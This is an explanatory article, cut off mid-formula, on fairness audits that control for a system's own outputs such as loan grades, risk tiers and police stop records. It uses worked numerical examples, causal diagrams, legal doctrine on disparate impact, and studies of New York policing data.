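# Fairness audits that control for the audited system's own grades, ratings and risk tiers

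## What does it mean to control for something the system itself produced?

A fairness audit is a study of whether an institution's decisions favor some groups of people over others without good reason. Auditors study banks, employers, universities and police forces, as well as the software these institutions use. They usually go beyond group averages and compare people who are alike in some respect, such as income or a test score, to see whether a difference between the groups remains. This is a problem when the people are alike only in something the institution itself produced, such as its rating of them.

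Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to grade each application from A to E, and a loan officer then approves or refuses it, mostly on the basis of the grade. An auditor wants to know whether the lender treats Black and white applicants the same, so she compares their approval rates within each grade. The rates match, and she reports no disparity. Her figures may be accurate, but she has learned almost nothing about how the model assigned the grades. If approval depends only on the grade, approval rates within a grade will match even if the model graded unfairly.

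Race is the protected attribute here, a characteristic on which the law or the auditor forbids unjustified differences in treatment. For American lenders, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also lists color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The grade is a system-generated variable, meaning a grade, rating, tier, score, label or earlier decision that the audited system produced or helped to produce. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes a typical model that takes income, credit history and employment status and produces a credit risk level, so an auditor who controls for the risk level is controlling for the model's output.

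Write A for the protected attribute, G for the grade and Y = 1 for an approval. The total disparity is the difference in outcomes before anyone holds anything fixed:

P(Y = 1 | A = white) − P(Y = 1 | A = Black)

The conditional disparity is the difference that remains among people with the same grade g:

P(Y = 1 | A = white, G = g) − P(Y = 1 | A = Black, G = g)

Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share a value of it. An auditor can condition on the grade by adding it to a regression as a control, or by stratifying, which means calculating the gap separately for each grade. She can also condition by keeping only some of the records, which is easy to do without noticing. If the bank gives her a file of approved loans and she compares their interest rates, she has already conditioned on approval. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and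 fairness*, count all of these as conditioning, along with normalization, such as dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field.

### Why auditors condition at all

The total disparity may reflect real differences between the groups in risk or qualification, so an audit that reports only that figure can mislead. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give an example in which loan officers consider payment history, which correlates with race but is missing from the auditor's data. The auditor's regression can then suggest discrimination where there is none. This is omitted-variable bias, the error that comes from leaving out a legitimate factor that differs between the groups.

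The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose approval follows

Y = α + βA + γH + noise

where A is now 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants, and H is 1 for a clean payment history. If the auditor leaves H out, the coefficient that she estimates for race will on average be β + γδ, where δ is the difference between the groups in the share with a clean history. Say the bank approves 80% of applicants with a clean history and 40% of the rest, whatever their race, and that 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have one. Then β is zero, γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.2. The bank approves 68% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and all 8 points of the gap come from the omitted factor.

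Careful researchers have made errors of this kind. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a well-known study of parole hearings in which the share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero as the judges' food break approached. The original researchers attributed the drop to mental fatigue. Others then found that prisoners without an attorney, who won far less often anyway, were heard last in each session. Jung and colleagues call omitted-variable bias the rule rather than the exception, because hardly anyone can measure everything that affects a decision.

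An auditor needs to know how each variable in the file came about before controlling for it, because the data alone don't show whether the audited system produced it. If "grade B or better" replaces "clean payment history" in the earlier example and every number stays the same, the regression output is identical, and adding the control also removes the 8-point gap. But the bank produced the grade itself, whereas applicants already had their payment history when they came to the bank.

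If the grade doesn't justify the difference in treatment, controlling for it is also an error, which Jung and colleagues, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres, call included-variable bias. Avoiding this error can mean leaving out a control that belongs in the analysis. Jung and colleagues give zip code as a hard case. Because of residential segregation, one auditor may leave it out as a proxy for race, while another may include it as legitimate information about the applicant. Statisticians use the broader term "bad control" for a control that moves an estimate away from the effect the analyst wanted to measure. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) covers such controls.

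### Causal diagrams

Whether a control is good or bad depends on what causes what, which is usually shown in a causal diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. A variable can play several roles in such a diagram, and the loan example can illustrate each of them.

The grade is a mediator if race affects it and it in turn affects approval:

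race → grade → approval

The model doesn't need race as an input for this to hold. In segregated areas, a zip code is enough because it correlates with race.

A recent job loss is a confounder, a common cause of two variables:

grade ← job loss → default

It lowers the applicant's grade and also makes missed payments likelier, so low grades and defaults go together even if the grade does nothing to bring a default about. (In practice it may do something. Banks charge riskier applicants more, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a higher interest rate itself makes default likelier.)

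A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and the grade is one of these too:

race → grade ← savings

Suppose race and savings are unrelated among all applicants, and the model marks Black applicants down. Black applicants who still reach grade B will then tend to have more savings than white applicants in grade B, so race and savings are correlated within the grade.

According to Traag and Waltman, conditioning on a mediator or confounder blocks the association that passes through it, while conditioning on a collider lets through an association that was blocked. Conditioning on a variable downstream of a collider has part of the same effect, so the auditor with the file of approved loans has partly conditioned on the grade as well.

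Since one variable can be both a mediator and a collider, controlling for it can remove an indirect effect and introduce a bias at the same time. Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's savings and gives them weight, but the auditor has no record of them. She wants to know whether race directly affects the officer's decision. If she ignores the grade, her estimate includes any effect of race that passes through the model. If she controls for the grade, she introduces a correlation between race and savings. An officer who held Black applicants to a harsher standard might then show equal approval rates in grade B, because the Black applicants in that grade had more savings. Traag and Waltman see no straightforward way to isolate the direct effect when a second cause, such as savings here, is unrecorded.

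Several different causal diagrams will usually fit the same data, so drawing one is a claim about how the lender works, which someone may dispute. Some scholars also deny that race belongs in a causal diagram at all. The statistician Paul Holland held that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a race by experiment. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann asks what exactly we should imagine changing when we imagine a white applicant as Black, and whether it includes the clothes, the accent or the neighborhood. Traag and Waltman admit that they have no definitive answer, but they think it contrived to define bias without causes. An auditor can report the total and conditional disparities above without taking a view on whether race is a cause, because they are only counts, but she has to take one when she explains what produced them.

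### One step or the whole system

Auditors can reasonably ask both whether the lender's last step treats people with equal grades equally and whether its whole system treats equally creditworthy people equally.

The grade is a natural control in a study of the last step, because the loan officer starts from it (subject to the problem with savings), but a bad one in a study of the whole system, because it is part of what the auditor is examining. To study the whole system, she would want to compare applicants who were equally likely to repay, whatever grade the model gave them. That comparison doesn't measure the total disparity either, since the groups may differ in how likely their members are to repay. Žliobaitė's condition for fair models allows predictions to differ between groups only as far as characteristics other than the protected ones justify. Under that condition, group differences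 in the grade need a justification other than the grade itself.

Traag and Waltman make this distinction by defining a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as an effect along a causal path with at least one biased link. (Their sense of disparity is narrower than the statistical one used above.) In their example, gender unjustifiably affects a researcher's productivity, and productivity justifiably affects who gets a faculty position. The appointment step is free of gender bias, but the appointments are still unfair with respect to gender. The remedy depends on where the bias is, so retraining loan officers will not fix a skewed grading model.

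Whether an effect counts as direct depends on how finely the auditor draws the causal diagram. Adding an intermediate variable between race and approval can turn a direct effect into an indirect one, while the total effect stays the same. A finding that "the last step is clean" therefore depends on where the auditor decided that the last step begins.

Real decisions usually have more than two steps. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe hiring as a series of small decisions in sourcing, screening, interviewing, selection and evaluation, each with its own parts. They also describe a familiar argument over pay, in which one study finds that women earn less per hour than men in equivalent positions, and a rebuttal finds that the gap disappears after controlling for college grades and performance reviews. They respond by asking why the reviews, which the employer wrote, differ by gender.

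Loan grades and performance reviews have many relatives:

| System-generated variable | Who or what produces it | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Loan grade | The lender's scoring model | Approval, interest rate |
| Risk tier | A risk model at a court, insurer or hospital | Release, premium, extra care |
| Personal rating | Admissions officers | University admission |
| Job level | The employer, at hiring or promotion | Pay |
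| Recorded police stop | The officer who makes the stop | Search |
| Model-written summary | A language model that condenses a file | A reviewer's or another model's verdict |

Personal ratings and job levels have both led to long court disputes. The police stop is the least obvious example, because it looks like a plain record of an event. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011, asking whether officers searched people of different races at similar rates when those people were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. An officer had already chosen to stop each person in the data, so the results on searches leave open whether officers chose fairly whom to stop.

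### Treatment, impact and necessity

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on job discrimination, forbids employers from doing this in hiring, firing and pay (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2). The Constitution places a similar ban on government bodies. A person suing under it must show a discriminatory purpose, which Jung and colleagues note typically takes documents as well as statistics.

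Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks adequate justification, whatever the decision maker intended. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most Black employees, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law prohibits such a practice unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance. European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination.

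To defend a practice against a disparate-impact claim, an employer must show under the U.S. Code that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For a lender, the equivalent aim would be to judge creditworthiness. Business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination. The same section requires workers who sue to show that each practice they challenge causes a disparate impact, unless the parts of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis". In that case, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

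The disparate-impact doctrine is now in dispute in lending. The CFPB rule published in April 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims because its text has no language about effects. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the regulator had never taken that position in the regulation's nearly 50 years and that the rule took effect on July 21. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the CFPB rule on October 29, as announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Title VII's text includes a disparate-impact provision,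 and the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims too.

The choice of controls depends on the legal doctrine. The standard test for disparate treatment is what Jung and colleagues call a "kitchen sink" regression, in which the auditor controls for everything on file except clear proxies for the protected attribute and checks whether race still predicts the decision. For disparate impact, that test can hide the disparity it is meant to detect. They quote Ayres's point that in *Griggs*, controlling for the diploma would probably have shrunk the measured racial gap in hiring, even though the diploma requirement was the practice in dispute. The test can fail even for disparate treatment. Lenders once refused mortgages to whole minority neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining, and an analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighborhood would have found no racial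 discrimination.

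## How can controlling for a grade hide a disparity, or create one?

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Half of the applicants in each group are strong, meaning likely to repay, and half are weak. The lender's model grades each applicant High or Low. It gives a High to 90% of strong applicants in A but only 60% in B, and to 20% of weak applicants in A but only 10% in B.

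| | Strong, High | Weak, High | Strong, Low | Weak, Low | All High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 550 |
| Group B | 300 | 50 | 200 | 450 | 350 |

The auditor's file lists each applicant's group, grade and outcome, but not which applicants were strong. Her result when she controls for the grade depends on how the lender makes its final decision.

### Hiding a disparity

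Say a loan officer approves 80% of High applicants and 20% of Low applicants, whatever their group. Group A gets 440 approvals from its High applicants and 90 from its Low ones, for a rate of 53%. Group B gets 280 and 130, for a rate of 41%. The total disparity is 12 points, but the gap within each grade is zero.

In this case the causal diagram is a single chain:

group → grade → approval

Group affects approval only through the grade, so comparing people with the same grade shows no disparity. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias, because the control removes part or all of the effect the analyst set out to measure. The zero correctly describes the officer's decisions, since the officer does treat people with the same grade equally.

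Applicants in A and B are equally strong, so applicant strength doesn't explain the total disparity of 12 points. The lender approves 74% of strong applicants in A and 56% in B, and 32% of weak applicants in A and 26% in B. The gap within each grade would still be zero if the model gave a High grade to only one in ten strong B applicants.

### Creating a disparity

Now the grades stay the same, but a reviewer who never looks at them replaces the officer. He works from bank statements that the auditor doesn't have, and he approves 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones in both groups. Each group gets 500 approvals, so there is no total disparity, and none among strong applicants or among weak ones.

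If the auditor controls for the grade, she finds a disparity anyway. Among High applicants, the reviewer approves 75.5% in A and 78.6% in B, and among Low applicants, he approves 18.9% in A and 34.6% in B. To get one figure, she can average the two gaps, weighting each by its grade's share of all applicants (900 are High and 1,100 are Low). This grade-adjusted gap is about 10 percentage points in favor of B, so she might conclude that the reviewer favors B.

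The diagram for this case has a collider in it:

group → grade ← strength → approval

Like race and savings in the earlier example, group and strength are unrelated among all applicants but related within a grade. The model rarely gives a Low to strong applicants from A but often gives one to strong applicants from B, so only 11% of A's Low applicants are strong, compared with 31% of B's. The reviewer can see who is strong and approves them, so he approves a larger share of B's Low applicants than of A's. The grade has no effect on his decisions, so there was no indirect effect for the control to remove.

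Epidemiologists found the same pattern in data on newborns. Cinelli and colleagues recount that babies of mothers who smoked died more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers died less often. One plausible explanation is that birth weight is a collider. A smoker's baby may be small because of the smoking, whereas a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be deadlier.

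### Reversing a disparity

Now suppose the reviewer does discriminate against group B, approving only 80% of its strong applicants, while everything else stays the same. Group B's approval rate falls to 45%, against 50% for A. A now has the higher approval rate within the High grade (75.5% to 70.0%), but B still has the higher rate within the Low grade (31.5% to 18.9%). The Low-grade gap is larger and covers more applicants, so the grade-adjusted gap favors B by about 4.5 points, and the auditor would wrongly report that the reviewer favors B.

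He could lower his approval rate for strong B applicants further, to about 72%, without detection. The grade-adjusted gap reaches zero only at that point, when B's overall approval rate is 9 points below A's. An auditor who looked at the grades separately would at least notice that B was ahead in one and behind in the other. But if the penalty were 3 points instead of 10, B would be ahead in both grades, and she would not have that warning.

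The table sets the three cases side by side, with gaps in percentage points (A minus B):

| | Officer follows the grade | Reviewer judges strength fairly | Reviewer penalizes strong B applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, A and B | 53% and 41% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 45% |
| Approved within High | 80% and 80% | 75.5% and 78.6% | 75.5% and 70.0% |
| Approved within Low | 20% and 20% | 18.9% and 34.6% | 18.9% and 31.5% |
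| Total gap | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grade-adjusted gap | 0 | −10.1 | −4.5 |
| Gap among strong applicants | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gap among weak applicants | 6 | 0 | 0 |

One formula gives the size of the shift in all three columns. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, derive it for two groups of equal size, and in terms of the loan example it becomes:

adjusted gap = total gap − ½ × (difference in share graded High) × (D<sub>A</sub> + D<sub>B</sub>)

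Here D is the difference in approval rate between High and Low applicants within a group. The share graded High is 55% in A and 35% in B, so half the difference is 0.10. For the officer, D is 0.60 in both groups, so the adjustment subtracts 0.10 × 1.20, or 12 points. For the fair reviewer, the two values of D add up to about 1.005, so the adjustment subtracts 10.1 points from a gap of zero. For the reviewer who penalizes strong B applicants, they add up to 0.95, so the adjustment turns a gap of 5 points into one of −4.5.

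Binkytė and colleagues get the same expression, with the sign reversed, for the bias from ignoring a confounder as for the bias from adjusting for a collider. The adjusted figure is therefore the right one if the variable is a confounder, and the unadjusted figure is right if it is a collider. The data determine how much adjusting changes the figure, but not whether the change removes bias or adds it.

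### What happens to the regression coefficient

Most auditors use a regression instead of a table. Let X be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let G be the grade and Y the decision, and let U be an unmeasured cause of both, such as the applicant's strength. Leaving out constants, a linear version of the lender's process is:

G = aX + pU + noise

Y = cX + bG + qU + noise

The total effect of group on the decision is the direct effect plus the effect that runs through the grade:

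total effect = c + a × b

For the officer who follows the grade, a is 0.20, b is 0.60 and c is zero, so the total is again 12 points. If U is unrelated to group, a regression of the decision on group alone will on average recover this total, even though the regression omits U.

The result of adding the grade depends on U. When all variables are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient on group is:

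(r<sub>XY</sub> − r<sub>XG</sub> × r<sub>YG</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>XG</sub>²)

where each r is a correlation. In this model r<sub>XY</sub> is c + ab, r<sub>XG</sub> is a, and r<sub>YG</sub> is b + ac + pq. Substituting these, the terms in ab cancel and the coefficient becomes:

c − apq / (1 − a²)

Cinelli and colleagues give this result separately for the case with no direct effect and for the case where the grade doesn't affect the decision. If nothing unmeasured affects both the grade and the decision, pq is zero and the coefficient is c, the direct effect. The auditor then has a sound answer about the last step, but not the total effect. If something unmeasured does affect both, the coefficient gives her neither the direct effect nor the total effect.

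After scaling, the fair reviewer's decisions give a = 0.201, p = 0.603 and q = 0.8, with b and c both zero. The formula then gives −0.101, so the regression shows a 10.1-point preference for B even though the reviewer is fair.

The direction of the error is predictable in cases like this one. If the model favors group A, and strength improves both the grade and the decision, then a, p and q are all positive, and controlling for the grade makes the lender's treatment of B look better than it is. Other things equal, this error grows with a, so it is largest when the model is most unfair.

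Recording U would solve the problem. Among strong applicants with a High grade, the fair reviewer approves 90% in both groups, and the two groups' approval rates are also equal in every other combination of strength and grade. If the auditor cannot record U, Cinelli and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the conclusion. For the reviewer who penalizes strong B applicants, a regression that controls for the grade puts B ahead by about 4.6 points (it weights the two grades slightly differently from the table). Solving the formula for c shows that the direct effect would favor A if pq were above roughly 0.22. An unmeasured factor with an effect of 0.5 on the grade and 0.45 on the decision would be enough. In the example, pq is about 0.45, twice what is needed. A real auditor would have to argue about how large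 pq could plausibly be.

### Coarse tiers

Models often produce a fine-grained score, which the lender sorts into a few tiers. If the loan officer sees the score but the auditor sees only the tier, controlling for the tier doesn't account for differences in score within it.

Suppose High covers all scores from 60 to 100, and the officer approves 90% of applicants who score 80 or more and 70% of those who score from 60 up to 80. In group A, 400 of the 550 High applicants score 80 or more, compared with 150 of the 350 in group B. The officer therefore approves 465 High applicants from A (84.5%) and 275 from B (78.6%). An audit that controls for tier would find a 6-point gap within High, even though the officer treats applicants with equal scores equally.

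The auditor might blame the officer for this gap. The lender would reply that the auditor should control for the exact score. If she did, the gap would vanish, whether or not the scores were fair.

For a linear model, Cinelli and colleagues work out how much of a mediated effect survives when the analyst controls for a variable that the mediator affects, as a tier is affected by a score. The surviving share is:

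(1 − m²) / (1 − a²m²)

where m is the correlation between score and tier, and a is now the correlation between group and score. With a at 0.2, tiers that correlate 0.9 with the score leave about 20% of the effect in place. Tiers that correlate 0.7 with it leave about 52%. So two lenders with equally unfair scores and officers who follow them equally closely could show quite different gaps within tiers, simply because one of them uses more tiers than the other.

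The same fraction appears when an auditor wants to control for a legitimate factor but has only a rough proxy for it. Binkytė and colleagues give the example of using a postal code as a proxy for socio-economic status, which nobody can measure exactly. The gap that remains after controlling for the postal code is an error, whereas the gap that remains after controlling for the score is what is left of a real effect. A small gap within tiers may be either of these, or may reflect some unfairness on the officer's part.

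### The diploma in *Griggs*

A control can hide a disparity even if the institution did not produce the control itself. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) describes a power plant in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. When it ended that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind the rule and noted that the company had applied it fairly to white and Black workers.

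Suppose 100 white and 100 Black workers ask for a transfer, and the company transfers everyone who has a diploma and nobody else. If 40 of the white workers and 10 of the Black workers have diplomas, the transfer rates are 40% and 10%. When the auditor controls for the diploma in a regression, the 30-point gap disappears, because workers of both races have a transfer rate of 100% with a diploma and 0% without one. The diploma rule then appears to explain the gap it caused.

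Ayres makes this point about the case. According to the Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, he sees a disparate impact study as a test of what happens when an employer applies one process to people of different races. Controlling for the diploma removes that process from the comparison.

The employer could object that diplomas may matter for the work. If they do, leaving them out of the regression causes omitted-variable bias, and the 30 points overstate the unjustified gap. The regression can't show whether diplomas matter, because its coefficients would be the same either way. The court therefore relied on other evidence. White employees without diplomas, hired before the company introduced the rule, had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions, which suggested that the jobs didn't require a diploma.

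The company later let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing two aptitude tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job, and the pass marks were close to the median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed. Controlling for test results would have raised the same problem as controlling for diplomas, but less obviously, because a test score looks more like a measure of merit.

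Schools issued the diplomas in *Griggs*, so the only fault in controlling for them is that they didn't justify the difference in treatment. A lender's own grade might justify a difference in treatment if it predicted repayment equally well for both groups, but the auditor would need evidence on repayment to know whether it did.

### Controlling for every input

The diploma rule had one input. A modern lending model may have thousands, and an auditor who controls for all of them is certain to find no effect of group, provided that group isn't among them. Suppose the model approves an applicant with probability f(x), where x is the full list of inputs. Then for every possible x:

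P(Y = 1 | group A, x) = f(x) = P(Y = 1 | group B, x)

The difference is zero for any f, even for a model that approves only people from zip codes where nearly everyone belongs to group A. The officer who follows the grade is the same case with the grade as the only input.

American lenders leave protected characteristics out of their models to comply with the law, so this situation is common. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit of an online lender, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note that an analysis controlling for the full set of risk variables would correctly find that race and gender have no effect of their own. The regression would in effect confirm that race is not an input to the model, which the auditor could also learn from the list of inputs. They also point out that a model without these inputs can still disadvantage a group if it systematically misjudges that group's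 risk.

Real audits rarely produce an exact zero. Outside researchers seldom have all of a lender's variables, and Coots and colleagues warn that omitting some can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is. The regression may also have the wrong form. If the auditor fits a straight line to a model with thresholds, the race coefficient can absorb some of the misfit and be nonzero even though the model never used race. As the auditor adds inputs and makes the regression more flexible, the coefficient will tend toward zero, though not always steadily. It would end up at zero even if none of the factors were legitimate, so this trend isn't evidence that legitimate factors explain the gap.

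### Collider bias in audits of classifiers

Auditors who can query a model directly often skip the regression. They submit a record, change only the protected attribute, and see whether the output changes. The method copies field experiments in which researchers send matched pairs of applicants to the same employer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, call it the naive situation test and argue that it also has the problem of bad controls, because it holds every other variable in the record fixed, including those that shouldn't be controlled for.

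One example is a model that predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. Three white people and three Black people have the same education. Two of the white people and one of the Black people live in suburb A, and the rest live in suburb B. The model predicts a high salary for everyone in A and a low one for everyone in B. It passes an audit that changes a person's race but keeps their suburb, because the prediction never changes. But it predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white people and only one third of the Black people, even though suburb is irrelevant to what anyone should earn.

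Xu and colleagues attribute this to collider bias, since both race and salary affect where people live. A simpler explanation for the table is that suburb is an input to the model, which makes it a mediator between race and predicted salary. Controlling for it therefore hides the gap, just as controlling for the grade did with the loan officer. Suburb is a collider when the auditor asks about the salaries people actually earn. A variable can have one role for a real outcome and another for a model's prediction of it, so the auditor has to decide whether her diagram describes the outcome or the prediction.

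They propose holding fixed only the causes of salary, such as education, and averaging the model's predictions over variables like suburb, weighting each suburb by how common it is in outside data such as a census. On artificial data with a built-in collider, leaving the collider out cut the average error in the estimated direct effect from about 0.15 to 0.07.

They also simulated an audit with the Adult data set, a standard collection of American income records, of which they kept 46,447. They added an artificial suburb that depended on race and salary, and trained four kinds of classifier. Including the suburb raised accuracy from about 81% to nearly 90%, so a company would have a good commercial reason to use it. They then compared the two tests with a list of the people whom the simulated system really discriminated against:

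| | Naive test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged cases that were real (precision) | 65% to 87% | 81% to 99% |
| Share of real cases that the test flagged (recall) | 56% to 74% | 65% to 89% |

The ranges cover the four classifiers when the auditor checked 1% of the records. The naive test missed some people who had suffered discrimination and flagged others who hadn't. For the neural network, recall rose by barely more than one point, while precision rose from 83% to 97%.

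These results are good evidence that the mechanism can spoil an audit, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The researchers created the collider themselves and chose how strongly it depended on race and salary. They also assumed that the data set recorded every cause of salary, which let them identify the real victims.

The correction is also limited because Xu and colleagues' formula gives each suburb the same weight for both races. In their six-person example, the model predicts the same salary for Black and white people within each suburb, so the averages would be equal and the model would also pass the corrected test. Weighting the suburbs by where the members of each race live would restore the difference between two thirds and one third. But this would measure the disparity that arises through suburb as well as any direct use of race, and the auditor would have to decide whether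 to count the disparity through suburb.

Even if an audit drops the suburb from the file, comparing outcomes in a sample of cases can bring the problem back, because people who think a company has treated them unfairly are more likely to ask a regulator to look at their case. When Xu and colleagues simulated samples with too many or too few such cases, an audit based on the sample found about 40% of the discriminatory decisions by a random forest classifier, while their corrected test found about 65%. Binkytė and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring data from labor union records. Political belief and getting a job both affect who joins a union, so limiting the data to union members conditions on a collider, even if the regression doesn't control for membership.

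## When is it right to control for an earlier decision?

In the loan example, one lender produced both the grade and the approval. Often, though, the control is a decision made earlier by someone else, or moments before by the same person. Police records are the most disputed case. A department records the people its officers stop, but usually not those they see but don't stop. Any study of what officers do after a stop therefore conditions on the stop.

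The dispute centers on *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019), by the economist Roland Fryer, which draws partly on about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. Fryer asked whether officers used more force against Black and Hispanic civilians than against white ones, controlling for factors such as age, precinct, time of day and the civilian's behavior. He found racial differences in lesser kinds of force but none in lethal force. He knew that discrimination might affect who appears in police data, but he held that regression could still recover the effect of race if race was as good as random given the controls.

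Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, replied that this is not enough. If officers take race into account when they choose whom to stop, the white and minority civilians they stop will differ in ways that more controls often cannot fix.

### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and colleagues count every sighting of a civilian by an officer as an encounter. For each one, they ask what the officer would have done if a person of another race had been there in the same circumstances. This gives four kinds of encounter:

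| Kind of encounter | Would the officer stop a minority civilian? | Would the officer stop a white civilian? |
|---|---|---|
| Always-stop | Yes | Yes |
| Racial stop | Yes | No |
| Anti-white racial stop | No | Yes |
| Never-stop | No | No |

Nobody can tell from the records which kind a particular stop was, because that depends on what the officer would have done with someone else.

Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with white civilians and 1,000 with minority civilians, in identical circumstances. In each group, 200 encounters involve a serious crime, 100 involve something minor and 700 involve nothing unusual. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but in the minor ones they stop only minority civilians. They use force in 40% of serious stops and 10% of minor stops, whatever the person's race.

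The records then show 200 stops of white civilians, 80 of them with force (40%), and 300 stops of minority civilians, 90 of them with force (30%). An auditor with only these records would find a 10-point gap in favor of minority civilians. Over all encounters, however, police used force against minority civilians 90 times and against white civilians 80 times. The ten extra cases all followed stops that police would not have made if the civilian had been white.

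### Correcting the New York figures

To correct for this, Knox and colleagues make four assumptions. First, officers record every stop that involves force, and never use force without a stop. Second, officers never stop a white civilian where they would let a minority civilian pass, which rules out the third kind of encounter. Third, among civilians of the same race, force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in racial stops. Fourth, once the auditor has controlled for the recorded circumstances, encounters with minority and white civilians are alike in everything else that matters.

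The last assumption is strong, and nobody can test it without data on people whom officers did not stop. But Fryer's approach also requires it, along with the assumption that there are no racial stops. To measure only how officers treat people after a stop, the ordinary comparison requires a slightly weaker condition, that force is equally likely in racial and always-stop encounters with the same recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues reject this condition too, because an officer's unrecorded suspicion or sense of threat can lead to both a stop and force.

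Let ρ be the share of minority stops that are racial stops. Under the four assumptions, the average effect of race on force among stopped minority civilians is:

effect = recorded gap + ρ × (force rate among stopped white civilians)

The ordinary comparison uses the white force rate to estimate how often stopped minority civilians would have faced force had they been white. But officers would not have stopped a fraction ρ of them in that case, so the force rate for that fraction would have been zero. In the example, ρ is one third, so the effect is −0.10 + ⅓ × 0.40, or 3.3 percentage points, which is the extra ten cases out of 300 stops.

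The assumptions give only a range for the effect among all stops, including stops of white civilians. To calculate the effect exactly, the auditor would need to know how the force against minority civilians divides between racial and always-stop encounters. In the example, the range runs from −2 to 4 points, and the true effect is 2.

Stop records say almost nothing about ρ, so Knox and colleagues took it from two earlier studies. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss had compared New York's stop rates with earlier arrest rates for each race, and their results imply that differences in arrests could not account for 32% of stops of Black civilians. Goel, Rao and Shroff had found that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white suspects but only 2.5% of Black suspects, which implies that ρ is at least 34%. With the lower estimate, the correction is large:

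| Effect attributed to race | Ordinary comparison | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black civilians | 3.9 | At least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | At least 13.0 |
| Times officers laid hands on a Black or Hispanic civilian | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of all force against Black and Hispanic civilians | 10% | 39% |

Knox and colleagues have since corrected the article twice. In an *Erratum* (2020), they lowered the text's figure for Hispanic suspects pushed against a wall from at least 26 extra cases per 1,000 to at least 22. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table's estimates for Black civilians. Both changes are small and do not affect the conclusions.

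The 39% includes all force that would not have happened if the civilian had been white from the start, even force after a racial stop in which the officer then behaved as he would have with a white civilian. So it doesn't show that officers treat people differently by race once they have stopped them. In the worked example, officers treat the people they stop the same regardless of race, and the corrected effect is still positive.

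### Discrimination at the second stage

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend studies that use selected records, as long as the studies are limited to a narrower question. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The arrest comes after the officer has perceived the person's race, but before the prosecutor has. In principle, someone could change the race stated in the report after the arrest and see whether the prosecutor decides differently. The arrest is already fixed in that experiment, even if it was discriminatory.

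Let M = 1 mean that police arrested the person, let Z be the race the prosecutor perceives, and let Y(z, 1) be the charging decision the prosecutor would make about an arrested person perceived as race z. The quantity they want is the average of Y(Black, 1) − Y(white, 1) among people with M = 1. They can estimate it under a condition they call subset ignorability:

Y(z, 1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

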